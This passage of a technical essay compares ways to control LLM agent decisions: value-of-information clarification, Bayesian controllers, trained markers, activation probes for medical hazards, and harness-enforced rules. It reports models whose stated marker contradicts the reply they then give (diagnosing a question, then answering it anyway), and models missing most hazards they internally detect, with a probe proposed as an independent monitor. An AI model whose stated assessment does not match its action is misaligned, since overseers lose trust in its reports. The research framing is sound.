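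*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also counts the information an agent gains by acting, since the user may correct a mistake. If correcting the meeting loses 2 points, booking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 points, compared with 9 for asking first. If a correction loses 5 points, booking at once is worth 8.5, so the assistant should ask.

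Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the part of an agent system that chooses among models and tools should make all its decisions consistently with Bayesian reasoning. The language models themselves need not be Bayesian. A controller holds a probability for a fact that matters, such as whether some code will pass its tests. It updates the probability after each message and pays for another check only if the value of information exceeds the cost. The update is

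new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the message)^α,

where a weight α below 1 discounts an unreliable or repetitive source.

Suppose the code has a 50% chance of passing, and a reviewer approves 90% of good code and 60% of bad code. One approval raises the chance to 60%. A second approval would raise it to 69% if it were independent, but a second call to the same model may repeat the first call's mistake. If the second approval gets half weight (α = 0.5), the chance rises only to 65%.

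*Position* illustrates this design with sketches and reports no experiments. It concedes that there is little evidence that prompted systems need an explicit Bayesian layer, and that simple prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks. Much simpler rules, such as a count or a checklist, have done well so far. A developer could start with a simple rule and estimate the probabilities only if its mistakes turn out to be serious.

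### What each repair changes

The repairs tested so far act at different points between the assessment and the action.

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better wording | The model's general readiness to act, or its understanding of the criterion | Very little | Small search agents told their budget answered at the deadline, whatever they had found |
| Reasoning first | What the model works out before it acts | Tokens and delay | Qwen3-32B often gave up on sources that would have recovered |
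| Training | The model's habits | Training data and a training run | Search-R1 was no likelier to stop after a longer run of failures |
| Showing the model its judgement | What the model reads before it acts | A longer prompt, sometimes an extra call | Small search agents ignored a running count, and beliefs in the prompt did not reliably improve play |
| Forcing the action with a probe | The token that starts the action | Access to activations, and new labels for each model | Most of the largest gain was also available by removing the tool |
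| Enforcement by the harness | Which actions are possible | Engineering, sometimes extra calls | A policy controller spoiled more decisions than it corrected on three of four task types combined |

Only the last two take the choice away from the model. A rule in a prompt can be mistaken for an enforced one. In Matsnev's pseudocode, a program compares the score for missing information with a threshold, but in the experiments the threshold was an instruction in the prompt, which the model was supposed to apply in the same call that produced the score.

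When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of incomplete shopping requests that GLM-4.7 asked about rose from 64% to 83%. A program comparing fixed scores with the threshold would not have asked more often. These were separate runs, so chance may explain part of the rise. The rest would mean that the new threshold changed the model's scores or that the model didn't apply it consistently.

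More self-assessment may also distract a model from its task. Average task success across five models and five benchmarks fell from 28.6% when the model gave only a confidence score to 27.0% when it gave Matsnev's full set of scores and explanations. Matsnev attributes the drop to effort spent reasoning about whether the request was complete, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Training the model to choose first

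Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, propose a repair that uses only the model's own output. They collected science questions with faults such as a false premise or missing information. When they asked Qwen2.5-72B whether each question had a problem, it said "yes" to 95.0% of them. When they simply told it to answer, it objected to only 10.8%. The 95.0% is weak evidence that the model recognized the faults, because every test question was faulty and a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%.

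The model was fine-tuned to begin each reply with one of two markers, one for diagnosing the question and one for answering it. The training loss counted the marker separately so that the many tokens of a long answer wouldn't outweigh it. The model then objected to 67.8% of the faulty questions. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, hardly changed.

However, the marker is only text, and the model can contradict it. In a version trained on a GPT model's outputs, 27.5% of replies to faulty questions did not match their marker. On GPQA, that version produced the diagnosis marker for 19.9% of questions and then answered all of them anyway.

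The training data may be partly responsible. Ahn and colleagues drew every training question from their faulty collection and paired each one with both markers, so the examples never showed when to use each marker. A harness could read the marker and run a matching prompt, which would at least prevent the mismatch, but Ahn and colleagues did not test this.

### Reading the judgement from inside the model

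A probe doesn't require the model to report its assessment, but training one requires labels. Cheng and colleagues needed 40,000 runs per model to label their arithmetic problems. Code could then easily act on the probe's output, because a tool call starts with a single token.

A warning about a medical danger has no such token. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

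The share of hazards caught isn't comparable with the probe's AUROC, although Basu and colleagues describe the difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. The share of hazards caught depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, whereas the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks the cases. The program that scored the replies also missed indirect advice, such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. With a better scoring program, the measured share of hazards caught rose to 72.9%.

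The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell whether a case was a real patient message would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

Their attempts to correct the model by changing its internal activations had little success. The best method, which steered activations along the difference between caught and missed hazards, corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. Setting twenty features associated with hazards to typical values changed nothing. In a second model, built around readable medical concepts, changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 caught ones, which was no better than changing random concepts. The comparison counts only hazardous cases, so it doesn't show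 whether steering also caused more false alarms.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. This seems more promising than steering, because the warning would not depend on changing the model's reply. They did not test such a monitor, and a fair test would need hazardous and harmless cases from the same source.

### How much the harness should decide

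An enforced rule can remove one bad action and let the model choose among the rest. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a backup search tool, one version of the harness disabled the failing tool after five useless results. The agent could still use the backup or answer. Because the model keeps that choice, such a rule can usually do less damage than a controller that replaces the model's decision.

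Even a narrow rule can block every useful action, as the airline rule did when it blocked the tools needed to authenticate a customer. A developer has to check that at least one useful action remains in every state.

### Objections to explicit control

Stronger models may decide well without a separate rule, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in telecom support, but the controller still made each conversation there far cheaper.

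Enforced rules are worth keeping as models improve, because a better model only makes forbidden calls rarer, whereas a harness can block every call that its rule correctly identifies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker reason, that no model upgrade can replace the harness because the model sees only what the harness puts in its prompt. This is right about missing information but less convincing about decisions, because a capable model that sees an error message may well choose the right response on its own.

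Extra calls take time and money, so an extra assessment is worth making only if its value of information exceeds what those calls use. Suppose an assessment changes the action in 10% of cases and gains 0.15V on average when it does. Its value is then 0.015V, so it is worth making if the time and money are equivalent to 0.01V, but not if they are equivalent to 0.02V.

Stating the budget in the prompt would have been a better choice than the enforced rule in Zhang and colleagues' test if each side-channel question had carried the same penalty as a search. Reading the judgements from the agent's existing reasoning avoids this penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 points per call, combining that method with the budget text did better than the budget text alone for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

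Fixed rules can also fail when the model changes. When Matsnev's prompt set the threshold at 0.75, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked a question in response to about 98% of incomplete household requests, and GPT-5.1 did so for about 4%. A developer who switched models and kept the threshold could end up with an assistant that almost never asks. Under implicit control, a new model may also be more or less inclined to ask, but with an explicit rule the developer can compare the new scores with the old ones and reset the threshold.

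Most comparisons of explicit and implicit control are between whole systems. The explicit version often has clearer prompts, more calls or a better record of earlier steps, any of which could produce the gain. The results of Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest how much such differences matter. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in the same harness were within 4.9 points of each other.

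A fairer test would keep the assessment the same and change only whether the model or the code makes the final choice. Zhang and colleagues come close to this when they compare a running count with an enforced rule. The enforced rule did better for two of the three models, but only the enforced rule used the threshold of five.

### When to leave the decision to the model

Implicit control is the better choice when a task is short and its mistakes are easy to correct. It also suits work where nobody can list the useful actions in advance or say what makes an action right. Fixing faults in a code library is an example, and a controller had few decisions to make there.

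A developer also shouldn't enforce a rule if its signal can't tell good cases from bad ones, or if the model is right more often than the rule when they disagree. The developer can check this beforehand by running the rule in the background, logging every disagreement, and having people judge a sample of those cases.
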